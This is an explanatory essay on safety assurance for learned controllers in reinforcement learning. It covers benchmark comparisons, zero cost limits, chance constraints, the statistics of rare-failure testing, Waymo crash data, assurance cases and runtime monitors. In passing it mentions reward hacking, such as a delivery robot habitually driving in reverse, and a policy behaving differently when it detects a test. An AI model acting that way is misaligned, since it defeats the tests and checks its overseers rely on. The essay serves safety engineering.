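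The researchers compared SB-TRPO with ten older methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. They gave every older method a cost limit of zero and trained all the methods with five seeds each for 20 million steps. In two of the tasks, Car Goal and Point Goal, a simulated robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards and fragile vases. The researchers measured the share of episodes without a violation and the "safe reward", which is the average reward when every episode with a violation scores zero.

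| Method | How it handles the limit | Car Goal: clean episodes | Car Goal: safe reward | Point Goal: clean episodes | Point Goal: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | Trust region with recovery steps | 89% | −1.9 | 88% | −2.2 |
| CPO | Trust region with recovery steps | 82% | −0.73 | 86% | −1.3 |
| RCPO | Lagrangian | 77% | 0.21 | 85% | −0.01 |
| PCPO | Projection back towards the limit | 77% | −0.75 | 81% | −1.3 |
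| TRPO-Lag | Lagrangian | 75% | 0.23 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPPO-PID | Lagrangian with damping | 69% | −0.59 | 81% | −1.8 |
| SB-TRPO | Partial cost reduction | 66% | 1.4 | 68% | 1.6 |
| P3O | Rising penalty | 52% | 0.36 | 64% | −0.02 |
| PPO-Lag | Lagrangian | 45% | 1.2 | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region, then projection | 27% | 1.6 | 34% | 2.2 |
| CUP | Projection back towards the limit | 15% | 0.93 | 15% | 0.95 |

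The two safest methods have negative rewards, which robots in these tasks get by moving away from the goal. In the researchers' videos of Car Goal, both avoided the area where the goals and hazards were. A vehicle that stayed at its starting point would have scored better. SB-TRPO has the best safe reward of any method that had no violations in at least half its episodes, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation.

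No method came close to zero violations on these tasks. If an engineer counted each episode as one demand on a safety function and each violation as a dangerous failure, even the best result, 89 percent of episodes without a violation, would just miss level 1, which allows fewer than one failure in ten demands. Touching a simulated hazard is much less serious than a real dangerous failure, though. Under the usual cost limit of 25, SB-TRPO would have passed on Car Goal, where its average cost was 18.

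Results were much better on easier tasks. SB-TRPO scored 100 percent on a task in which a hopping robot must stay below a speed limit. That score is rounded, since the average cost was 0.00028, not zero. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, at most about one episode in 3,600 contained a violation.

### Raising the limit to 15

Wagner and colleagues then raised the cost limit to 15 for four of the older methods on four tasks, which did not include Car Goal. On Point Goal, the share of clean episodes fell from 88 to 66 percent for C-TRPO, from 86 to 69 percent for CPO, and from 85 to 71 percent for RCPO. Their safe rewards rose to 1.2, 0.29 and 1.0, respectively. TRPO-Lag instead had slightly more clean episodes and less reward.

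The effect was most extreme for a swimming robot with a speed limit. With CPO, 99 percent of episodes had no violations when the violation budget was zero, but only 0.1 percent had none when it was 15. Nothing in the training algorithm favors staying below the budget if breaking the speed limit earns more reward. Under the ALARP rule, by contrast, an owner who has met the target must still reduce risk further wherever reasonably practicable.

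The researchers conclude that on the easier tasks, including one in which a car drives in circles, the looser limit made the older methods less safe without substantially improving reward, but their table doesn't fully support this. On the circle task, the looser limit raised CPO's safe reward from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, compared with 7.5 for SB-TRPO. It led to more violations by CPO and C-TRPO, but it also got them to do the task.

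Their objection to treating the limit as a definition of safety is stronger. They report that the amount of violation needed for learning to progress is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the speed-limit tasks, and that it also varies with the algorithm and the network. A limit chosen to let learning progress is a training setting and doesn't measure how much harm anyone would tolerate. A developer could train with whatever limit works best, then accept or reject the finished policy based on its violation probability.

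### Can zero be a standard?

Wagner and colleagues reject positive limits on principle. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In some applications, any cost above zero represents a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person.
2. A positive cost limit permits some of these events.
3. In such applications there is "no meaningful notion of an 'acceptable' amount of catastrophic failure".
4. The limit should therefore be zero.

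An engineer would dispute the third step. Aviation regulators specify a tolerable rate of catastrophes, and people board aircraft knowing that some crash. If regulators required a rate of zero, no aircraft could qualify. Regulators can tolerate a rate without approving of the deaths, and an airline still has to investigate each one.

The engineer's other objection is that testing can't demonstrate a failure rate of zero. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes has a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, so a clean record is evidence only of a low failure rate. A mathematical proof could rule out failure, but only in a model of the world. In a real warehouse, somebody can always step out from behind a shelf too late for any vehicle to stop.

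Zero cost makes more sense as a training target than as an acceptance test. Wagner and colleagues partly use it that way. Their convergence result covers cases where the lowest achievable cost is above zero, and they recommend adding safeguards at deployment. Training toward zero resembles ALARP in that both call for reducing risk further even when it is already within a budget.

But their idealised target, unlike ALARP, has no point at which risk is low enough. Under it, reward matters only when choosing among the policies that cause the least harm. A vehicle that never moves therefore ranks above one that makes a million deliveries with a one in a trillion chance of a collision. A warehouse owner would prefer the vehicle that makes the deliveries, and so would a British court.

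### Chance constraints and tail risk

Some researchers have moved towards the engineer's criterion by constraining the violation probability directly. Mestres and colleagues write this *chance constraint* as

P(every state in the episode is safe) ≥ 1 − δ

In principle, this lets a developer train for a violation probability of at most δ. In practice, they found that training on this probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the algorithm gets only a single yes-or-no result per episode. They trained on a per-step cost instead and used the argument from their appendix to connect it to the probability.

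The resulting policies worked on a humanoid robot and on a small drone that avoided approaching obstacles, but the researchers acknowledge that their experiments didn't use enough episodes to meet the requirement for their guarantees. For an error of one percentage point, with a 1 percent chance of exceeding the error bounds at each update, their formula requires at least 120,000 episodes per update.

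Tail-risk measures keep the severity that a violation probability ignores. Chan and colleagues applied conditional value at risk to low rewards, but developers can also apply it, and value at risk, the cut-off it is built on, to high costs. For the worst 5 percent of episodes, the two policies with an average cost of 25 compare as follows:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 25 | 25 |
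| Violation probability | 100% | 2.5% |
| Value at risk, worst 5% | 25 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | 25 | 500 |

Value at risk excludes policy B's disasters because they occur in fewer than 5 percent of episodes. Conditional value at risk includes them, and it ranks the policies in the opposite order from the violation probability. A developer still has to decide whether frequency or severity matters more.

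Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, call the usual reliance on averages "expectation myopia", but they also find tail measures hard to use in training. Bad episodes are rare, so estimates of the tail are unstable, and the policy keeps changing while the algorithm collects them. Their method compares the whole distribution of costs with a reference distribution that the developer considers safe. If the two differ too much, the algorithm stops pursuing reward and reduces cost. The method counts every cost above the limit as equally bad, so with a limit of 25 it treats an episode with a cost of 26 like one with a cost of 1,000.

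An engineer has to convert even a chance constraint before comparing it with an integrity level. Mestres and colleagues trained robots in ten-second episodes, and an hour contains 360 of them. If 1 percent of episodes contained a dangerous violation, there would be 3.6 violations an hour. To meet even the weakest per-hour level, δ, the allowed probability of a violation per episode, would have to be below about 3 in 100 million.

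## What counts as evidence

To show that fewer than 3 episodes in 100 million contain a violation, a team would need about 100 million episodes with no violations. If each lasts ten seconds, a single robot would have to run for more than 30 years. Safety engineers ran into this problem decades ago and had to find other reasons for confidence. Benchmark researchers seldom face it because they test which algorithm is better, which takes far fewer episodes.

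### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails on each trip with probability p, independently of its other trips. The probability that it completes n trips without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so we can rule out every p that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

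p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials:

| Clean record | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 episodes | 6% |
| 3,000 episodes | 0.1%, or one in 1,000 |
| 3 billion hours | One in a billion hours |

Even 3,000 trips without a failure are weak evidence by an engineer's standards. If the delivery vehicle makes ten trips an hour, a failure rate of one in 1,000 trips is one failure every 100 hours, which is 1,000 times the maximum rate allowed for the lowest integrity level. A single aircraft would need about 340,000 years of nonstop flight to reach 3 billion hours, and a fleet of 10,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. One failure along the way raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the team needs over 50% more testing to make the same claim.

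The bound only measures how surprising the clean record would be if the failure rate were higher. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the policy's rate is lower, because that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test. The rule also assumes that the test trips resemble real ones, nobody changes the policy, somebody notices every failure, and the policy doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

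### Testing for a million years

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With ten copies, about as many as most projects could afford, the wait would be 114,000 years.

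Developers usually fix each bug as it appears. Butler and Finelli measured how fast six programs from an earlier experiment improved as their bugs were fixed, then extrapolated. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

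Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report diminishing returns from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

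Engineers also hoped to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same inputs difficult. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Weaker dependence is harder to detect. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it. Policies trained with different seeds in the same simulator probably share mistakes too, since they all learn from the same layouts and the same wrong value for the floor's friction.

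The argument does not apply to some systems that rarely receive input. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. An emergency shutdown function might qualify, but a policy that steers a vehicle several times a second does not.

Cheap computing has since made long simulated tests much easier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, but point out that someone then has to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each result was right. Other writers often credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, about one failure in 10,000 demands, but they deny ever having set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much its owner can spend.

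Engineers drew opposite conclusions from this. Some gave up on failure probabilities for software. Others cited the 1993 argument in defence of existing certification, which requires good development practice because nobody can demonstrate the failure probability. IEC 61508 seems inconsistent. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini still use failure probabilities, arguing that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is already making a claim about how often accidents will happen.

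### What prior confidence buys

If testing can't supply all the confidence, some of it has to exist before the test. Bayesian statistics handles this by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who starts with no opinion at all. After t₀ hours without a failure, that observer's probability that the system will last another t hours is

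R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure justify only even odds of another thousand. An observer who comes out of that test giving even odds of a million more failure-free hours must have more or less believed, before it began, that the system would run that long without failing.

Hardly any engineer can defend a probability for every possible failure rate. But an engineer who has studied the design might defend one statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that it contains no fault that could cause this failure." A later method called *conservative Bayesian inference* uses only that statement and assumes the worst about everything else. In its simplest form, it works like this:

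1. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is zero, and let b be the highest acceptable rate.
2. Put all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a rate just above b. Of all the unacceptable rates, this is the hardest to expose by testing. It produces n clean trials with a probability of about e^(−bn).
3. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that the rate is at most b after n clean trials is at least

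θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

For 95 percent confidence that a policy fails at most once in 1,000 trips, the formula requires the following:

| Prior confidence that the policy never fails | Clean trips needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,100 |
| 50% | 2,900 |
| 80% | 1,600 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | 0 |

A prior of 90 percent cuts the required testing by three-quarters. That is valuable when the target is one failure in 1,000, but a target of one failure in a billion hours would still require about 750 million hours of testing, or 85,000 years. At that level, confidence has to come almost entirely from the prior, so the source of the prior matters a great deal.

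One source of evidence is the developer's record. If a company with no earlier track record delivers n products and all of them succeed, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes 18. This reasoning requires that each past product has been shown to be ultra-reliable and that the next one is similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Mathematical proof is another source, but it is only as good as the model of the world it uses.

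Good development practice also helps, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that it fits this kind of prior rather well. Careful work to avoid and remove bugs is evidence that a program may have none left, but it does little to show whether a program that does have bugs fails once in a thousand hours or once in a million. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still hadn't agreed on what reliability anyone could claim from following its recommended practices.

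For a learned controller, most of these sources are weak. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a system works to be confident that it fails only once in a billion demands, and they consider this infeasible for machine learning. It is also hard to believe that a neural network steering through a busy warehouse has a failure rate of exactly zero. The method can instead start from confidence that the rate is very low, which adds only a little testing. But if the engineer can defend a prior of only 10 percent, the number of clean trips required in the table is higher than under the rule of three.

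### Why people trust airliners

According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority approved the Airbus A320, which depended on digital flight controls, even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its specification. The methods behind this record are mostly code review, analysis and testing, with very little formal proof.

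In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that tests and calculations can't establish the reliability that regulators certify, and that confidence in it comes from experience with aircraft in service. Airlines have flown broadly similar aircraft for an enormous number of hours, investigators have studied the crashes, and manufacturers have changed their designs slowly enough that the lessons still apply to newer aircraft. The paperwork makes the resulting reliability look as if engineers had calculated it in advance.

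This fits the statistics well, since only a large fleet accumulates enough operating time for a meaningful test. It also explains why a small change can be dangerous. The Boeing 737 had been in service for decades when Boeing added MCAS, a function that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two aircraft crashed. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute those crashes to a failure to deal with the hazard when the requirements were set, and they trace all modern aircraft failures to that stage. The old service record was little help because it included no experience with the new function.

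The same difficulty is worse when a policy is retrained. An aircraft designer can replace one pump and leave the rest alone, whereas a training run may change every weight in the network. The new policy may score almost the same as the old one and still fail in different situations, so it is unclear how much of the old policy's record applies to the new one.

### How a benchmark study argues

Wagner and colleagues followed the usual procedure in safe reinforcement learning when they compared SB-TRPO with ten older methods. They used public tasks and took the older methods from a public library by Ji and colleagues, keeping its default settings where they could. They averaged rewards and costs over the last 50 episodes of training and reported the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

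This is reasonable evidence about which algorithm tends to do better, but much weaker evidence about any policy someone might deploy. On the hopping robot, CPO had an average cost of zero, but 50 clean episodes from one policy rule out only failure rates above 6 percent. The policy was also still changing. Each update used 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes, so the last 50 such episodes come from three successive versions of the policy.

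Pooling episodes across seeds can bound the average failure rate of the trained policies, but that bound may not hold for each policy. Suppose a team trains ten policies and runs each for 300 episodes without a failure. By the rule of three, the 3,000 episodes give a bound of one failure in 1,000. But if nine of the policies never fail and the tenth fails once in 200 episodes, there is still about a 22 percent chance that all 3,000 episodes will be free of failures. The average failure rate is then one in 2,000, which is within the bound, but the tenth policy fails five times as often as the bound allows. If the team installs the tenth policy, the evidence about it is its own 300 episodes, which give a bound of one in 100.

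The mean across seeds sometimes describes none of the policies. On the hopping robot, Wagner and colleagues report that 60 percent of TRPO-Lag's episodes were free of violations, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across seeds. A spread that wide is possible only if each policy broke the speed limit in almost none of its episodes or almost all of them. Probably three seeds produced the first kind of policy and two produced the second.

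Five seeds aren't many for judging the algorithm either. If all five produce a good policy, up to 45 percent of seeds could still produce a bad one, by the same reasoning that leads to the rule of three. Running each policy for longer doesn't lower that limit, because it depends on the number of training runs.

### Benchmark tasks and real use

Benchmark designers choose tasks that separate good algorithms from bad ones. Wagner and colleagues used the most difficult level of the navigation tasks because it has the most hazards. An operational profile instead reflects the place where the system will operate. A benchmark can therefore be harder than the warehouse overall and still include too few of the problems that occur there.

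Suppose blind corners appear in one benchmark layout in 1,000, and a policy fails at half of them. A test of 3,000 episodes will include about three blind corners, and the policy has about a 22 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. That clean record would appear to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. But in a warehouse where one trip in 25 passes a blind corner, the same policy would fail on one trip in 50.

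If the team knows both frequencies, it can reweight the results or test more blind corners, but often it doesn't know which features matter. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in ordinary software in 1993. An operating system's reliability differed greatly from one site to another, and nobody could describe a site's demands well enough to predict the system's reliability there from tests done elsewhere.

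### Why comparison won, and what it is good for

Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) traces AI researchers' reliance on benchmarks to the late 1980s. Funding had collapsed after decades in which researchers judged progress mainly by theory and by one another's opinions. The US government then pushed the field towards measurable progress on set tasks. Funders could see from the scores what they were paying for, and newcomers could make a name by beating the best score without first winning a theoretical argument. Koch and Peterson think benchmarks sped the field up but also narrowed it by discouraging work that the scores didn't reward.

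An operational profile or a hazard analysis fits badly into such a system because it takes months, applies to one product, and doesn't put anyone first in a results table. A researcher who did that work for the delivery vehicle would have little to publish that drone researchers could use.

There is still a good case for benchmarks because they cost little and anyone can rerun them. Public baselines and code allowed Wagner and colleagues to expose weaknesses that the inventors of ten established methods had less reason to publicize. They had to leave out three other algorithms because no public code existed.

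Engineering evidence is often less public than machine learning evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complain that commercial incentives encourage secrecy and that their own field has recorded little about whether its methods work. For example, nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Machine learning researchers would probably have created a benchmark to measure this. A company choosing a training method is right to begin with published comparisons, as long as it then tests the policy it intends to use.

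### Driverless cars

Few learned controllers have a service record long enough to test these ideas. The best example is probably Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose driving software relies heavily on machine learning. Its latest comparison with human drivers, published in September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

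| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes, against number expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

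The crash counts are calculated from the rates and reductions that Waymo gives. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, and they do not include any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault. The company reports them to the federal road safety regulator, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis.

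Waymo's comparison with human drivers isn't perfect. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and many drive older cars. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that still found 90 percent fewer injury claims in a comparison with recent car models. The mileage data don't allow an adjustment for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance.

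None of this seems likely to explain away an 82 percent reduction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives some independent support. It compares the mix of crash types across all operators that report to the regulator and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. Because it doesn't use mileage, it can't measure how often any operator's vehicles crash.

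Splitting Waymo's record by city quickly weakens it as evidence. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. At the human benchmark rate of 0.22 per million miles, about two such crashes would be expected over that distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate.

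The total also combines many software releases, much as a benchmark study combines seeds. It is good evidence that Waymo's way of building and running cars has produced safe driving so far, but weaker evidence about the latest release. Waymo replies that researchers routinely group versions when they study safety technology, since dividing the miles would leave too few for firm conclusions. It uses a separate assurance case to decide whether a new release is safe enough. To show on its own record that it beats the human benchmark, a single release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The fleet covered roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, so a release could cover that distance if Waymo left it unchanged for about a month.

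Evidence about fatal crashes is much harder to gather. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for them because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman uses a rough human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better.

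The three crashes in the table's first row include any fatal crash that met Waymo's counting rules. If none of the three was fatal, the fatal crash rate could still be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles. If all three were, it could be as high as 2.9. In either case, Waymo's rate could match the rough human rate, and the data don't suggest that it is worse. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely only if fatal crashes resemble those that injure people. A rare fault whose crashes were mostly deadly might not show up in these data.

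Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal a kind that only a driverless car would cause. Finding that kind requires many miles of real driving. At its recent pace, the fleet has probably already driven more than 300 million miles. To show a fatal crash rate half the human one, it would need 600 million miles without a fatal crash.

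## Certifying the learned part or guarding it

Few developers can collect 600 million miles of evidence, so most need more than a service record to support a safety claim. Engineers present that support in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets a stated claim. The argument divides the main claim into smaller and smaller claims until each one rests on evidence such as a test result, a proof or a code review.

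Suppose the warehouse owner claims that the delivery vehicle will hit a person less than once in 100,000 hours. An assurance case could support this by showing that the policy trained on layouts like those in the warehouse and that a separate team tested it and couldn't get it to drive at people. Another case might hardly mention the policy and rely instead on a laser scanner that detects anything in the vehicle's path, brakes that act in time, and wiring that stops the policy from overriding them. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first approach the trustworthiness perspective and the second the dependability perspective.

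### How much credit the learned part gets

The dependability perspective comes from fields such as aircraft software, where engineers mainly try to keep faults out. They check that the specification meets the requirements, that the code matches the specification, and that no leftover code does harm. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for a neural network, so they would surround it with parts they understand, as engineers already do with bought-in software of unknown quality.

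Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives a further reason for doubt. If engineers could write down the right output for every input, they could probably program the task without machine learning. They use a learned component because they can't, so they have no complete specification to check it against. A guard, such as a brake controller, is easier to specify because it only has to detect danger, not find the best route to the goal.

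Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two perspectives, based on how much credit a system's assurance case takes for the learned part, from none to full. The extremes are hard to achieve. Suppose the policy on its own would hit somebody on 5 percent of trips, the vehicle makes ten trips an hour, and the guard fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the two fail independently, the vehicle hits somebody once every 2,000 hours on average, which is 50 times too often for the owner's claim. The owner needs either a much better guard or evidence of a better policy, and relying on that evidence means taking some credit for the learned part.

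Many guards need machine learning themselves to perceive their surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this as long as a simpler guard backs up each learned one, down to a final guard that uses no learning. A year later, they took a stricter view in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), writing that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance. They urged engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI.

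### Three requirements for the delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues take the trustworthiness approach with AMLAS-RL, which they adapted from AMLAS, a method for building assurance arguments about models that learn from prepared data. AMLAS-RL has six stages, and each produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. A team that can't meet a requirement goes back to an earlier stage.

The first stage sets the safety requirements. The team carried out a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which analysts ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or missing. They found that about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, could put the goods at substantial risk. They also noted that people who retrieve a damaged vehicle are in some danger. The result was three requirements, which in substance are:

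- SR1: The vehicle reaches the destination with energy left on at least 60 percent of missions.
- SR2: The vehicle is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps.
- SR3: The vehicle hits the obstacle on at most 10 percent of missions.

SR2 is ambiguous because its limit could apply to each visit to a zone or to the total across visits. A vehicle that spends 15 steps in each of three zones meets the limit on the first reading but breaks it on the second, which the hazard study supports. SR2 also gives no probability, so on a strict reading a single bad trip in a million breaks it. The published wording of SR3 is unclear too. It could be read as requiring only a 0.1 probability of avoiding the obstacle, and only a later check makes clear that 0.1 is the highest acceptable probability of a collision. That target is lenient, at the very edge of the lowest integrity level even if the obstacle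 matters at most once a year.

In the second stage, the team translates these system requirements into requirements for the learned part. For a camera that detects pedestrians, the team would work out how many missed pedestrians the whole car can tolerate. The delivery vehicle's policy controls everything the vehicle does, so the requirements carried over unchanged. The team flagged SR2 and SR3 for the developers, because a policy that heads straight for the goal tends to break them.

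### Plans in place of data

The third stage of AMLAS requires data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, so Imrie and colleagues apply these requirements to the simulator and the choice of episodes. For example, the simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the situations that the vehicle will meet. They say that their simulator captures the vehicle perfectly, which is easy to achieve because the vehicle exists only in simulation. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot, where the simulator's accuracy will be much harder to show.

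The stage produces plans for training, testing and verification instead of a dataset. The developers would initially train the policy for 500 episodes, with every object in a random position, and test it on 1,000 more. A separate verification team would run its own trials, including some that start close to the obstacle. The developers are not allowed to see the verification plan while they work, so they can't tune the policy to pass it.

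### The reward stands in for the requirements

In the fourth stage, the developers train the policy, so they must express the requirements as a reward. SR2 becomes a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone, and SR3 becomes a penalty of 10 for a collision. Neither penalty has the same form as its requirement. The twenty-first step in a zone incurs the same penalty as the first, although only the twenty-first breaks SR2. Without discounting, a policy that spends 40 steps in zones on one trip and none on the next receives the same total penalty as one that spends 20 on each, but only the first policy breaks SR2.

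The reward also doesn't include the 10 percent figure for collisions. The collision rate depends on how a penalty of 10 balances against faster progress during training. A high reward is therefore no evidence that the policy meets SR2 or SR3, and all the evidence has to come from the tests.

The verification team tested the finished policy in two sets of trials, then used model checking, in which a program calculates the probability of an outcome from a mathematical model. The team built the model from 5,000 further trials. The model tracks the vehicle's remaining energy, its distance from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether it has arrived or crashed. It omits which way the vehicle is facing, so the calculated probability is exact for a simplified version of the vehicle.

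| | Limit | Developers' test (1,000 trials) | Random starts (500 trials) | Starts 0.2–0.3 m from the obstacle (250 trials) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy generally complies but fails SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise returning to the third stage. That is the right decision, and testing near the obstacle was a good idea, because the policy would have passed if they had run only the random trials.

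The test results are weaker evidence than the pass marks suggest, though. With 500 random starts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 65 percent, and with 250 starts near the obstacle, from 51 to 64 percent, so neither test shows whether the policy meets SR1. The evidence for SR3 is stronger, because 27 collisions in 500 random trials would be very unlikely if the true rate were 10 percent.

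An average can't show that the policy meets SR2. If half the trips spent no time in unsafe zones and the other half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5 and half the trips would break the requirement. However, the average of 23.48 does prove that some trips went over the limit.

The table also shows a failure that the requirements largely do not address. In about 34 percent of the trips from random starts, the vehicle neither arrived nor collided, which means it ran out of energy. Successful trips in the developers' test took an average of only about 89 of the 250 available steps. A vehicle still driving at step 250 is probably stuck or going in circles, and none of the three requirements covers where it comes to rest.

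Reviewers have to check the mathematics of such a case as well as the results. As printed, the formulas for model checking swap the labels for arrival and collision, so they require a collision on at least 60 percent of missions. The printed reward subtracts a negative penalty, so the vehicle would gain reward by crashing. These are presumably misprints, but a model checker would still process the wrong formula.

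The sixth stage, deployment, is only a plan because the policy failed the fifth. The team would run the vehicle within a whole delivery mission and log the sequence of actions before each fault. They would also look for reward hacking, such as habitually driving in reverse, which endangers the load. If the vehicle still crashed or entered unsafe zones, they might add a *post-shield* as a guard, which replaces the policy's action with one known to be safe.

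### A monitor with a brake

A runtime monitor is a separate, usually simpler part that checks a controller's actions and can override them. For the delivery vehicle, it could be a program that compares the clear distance ahead with the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle needs 0.6 metres to stop. If the scanner measures less than that, the monitor cuts off the policy and brakes. A vehicle that starts 0.25 metres from a shelf could still move away if it stayed below about 0.6 metres per second while facing the shelf.

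Engineers can test and analyse this monitor without knowing anything about the neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby especially value guards so simple that they might contain no design faults at all, because such guards allow a neat argument:

1. Let p be the probability that the policy makes a dangerous move on a trip, and let q be the probability that the guard has any design fault.
2. A collision requires both a dangerous move and a faulty guard.
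3. Whether the guard has a fault was settled when engineers built it. It doesn't depend on how difficult today's trip is.
4. The probability of a collision is therefore at most p × q.

If p is 5 percent and the engineers are 98 percent confident that the guard is faultless, the bound is one collision in 1,000 trips. This bound is pessimistic in assuming that a faulty guard never works, but it leaves out worn brakes and broken scanners, which need their own failure rates. An engineer who has misjudged the warehouse could also be too optimistic about both p and q.

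The brake also has drawbacks. It will stop the vehicle for an empty cardboard box, and a stopped vehicle may block a fire door. Adelard describes a general trade-off in which tighter limits make an AI component easier to monitor but reduce the benefit of using it. The designers have to develop the policy and the guard together, or the policy may keep choosing efficient, safe manoeuvres that trigger the brake.

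Nuclear plants reduce such disruption by using three layers of systems. A control system runs the reactor efficiently, a limitation system corrects it when it nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, suggest something similar for self-driving cars. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a middle layer could treat it as an unknown obstruction and change lanes before the emergency brake has to act. The middle layer can use machine learning because the safety claim still depends on the brake.

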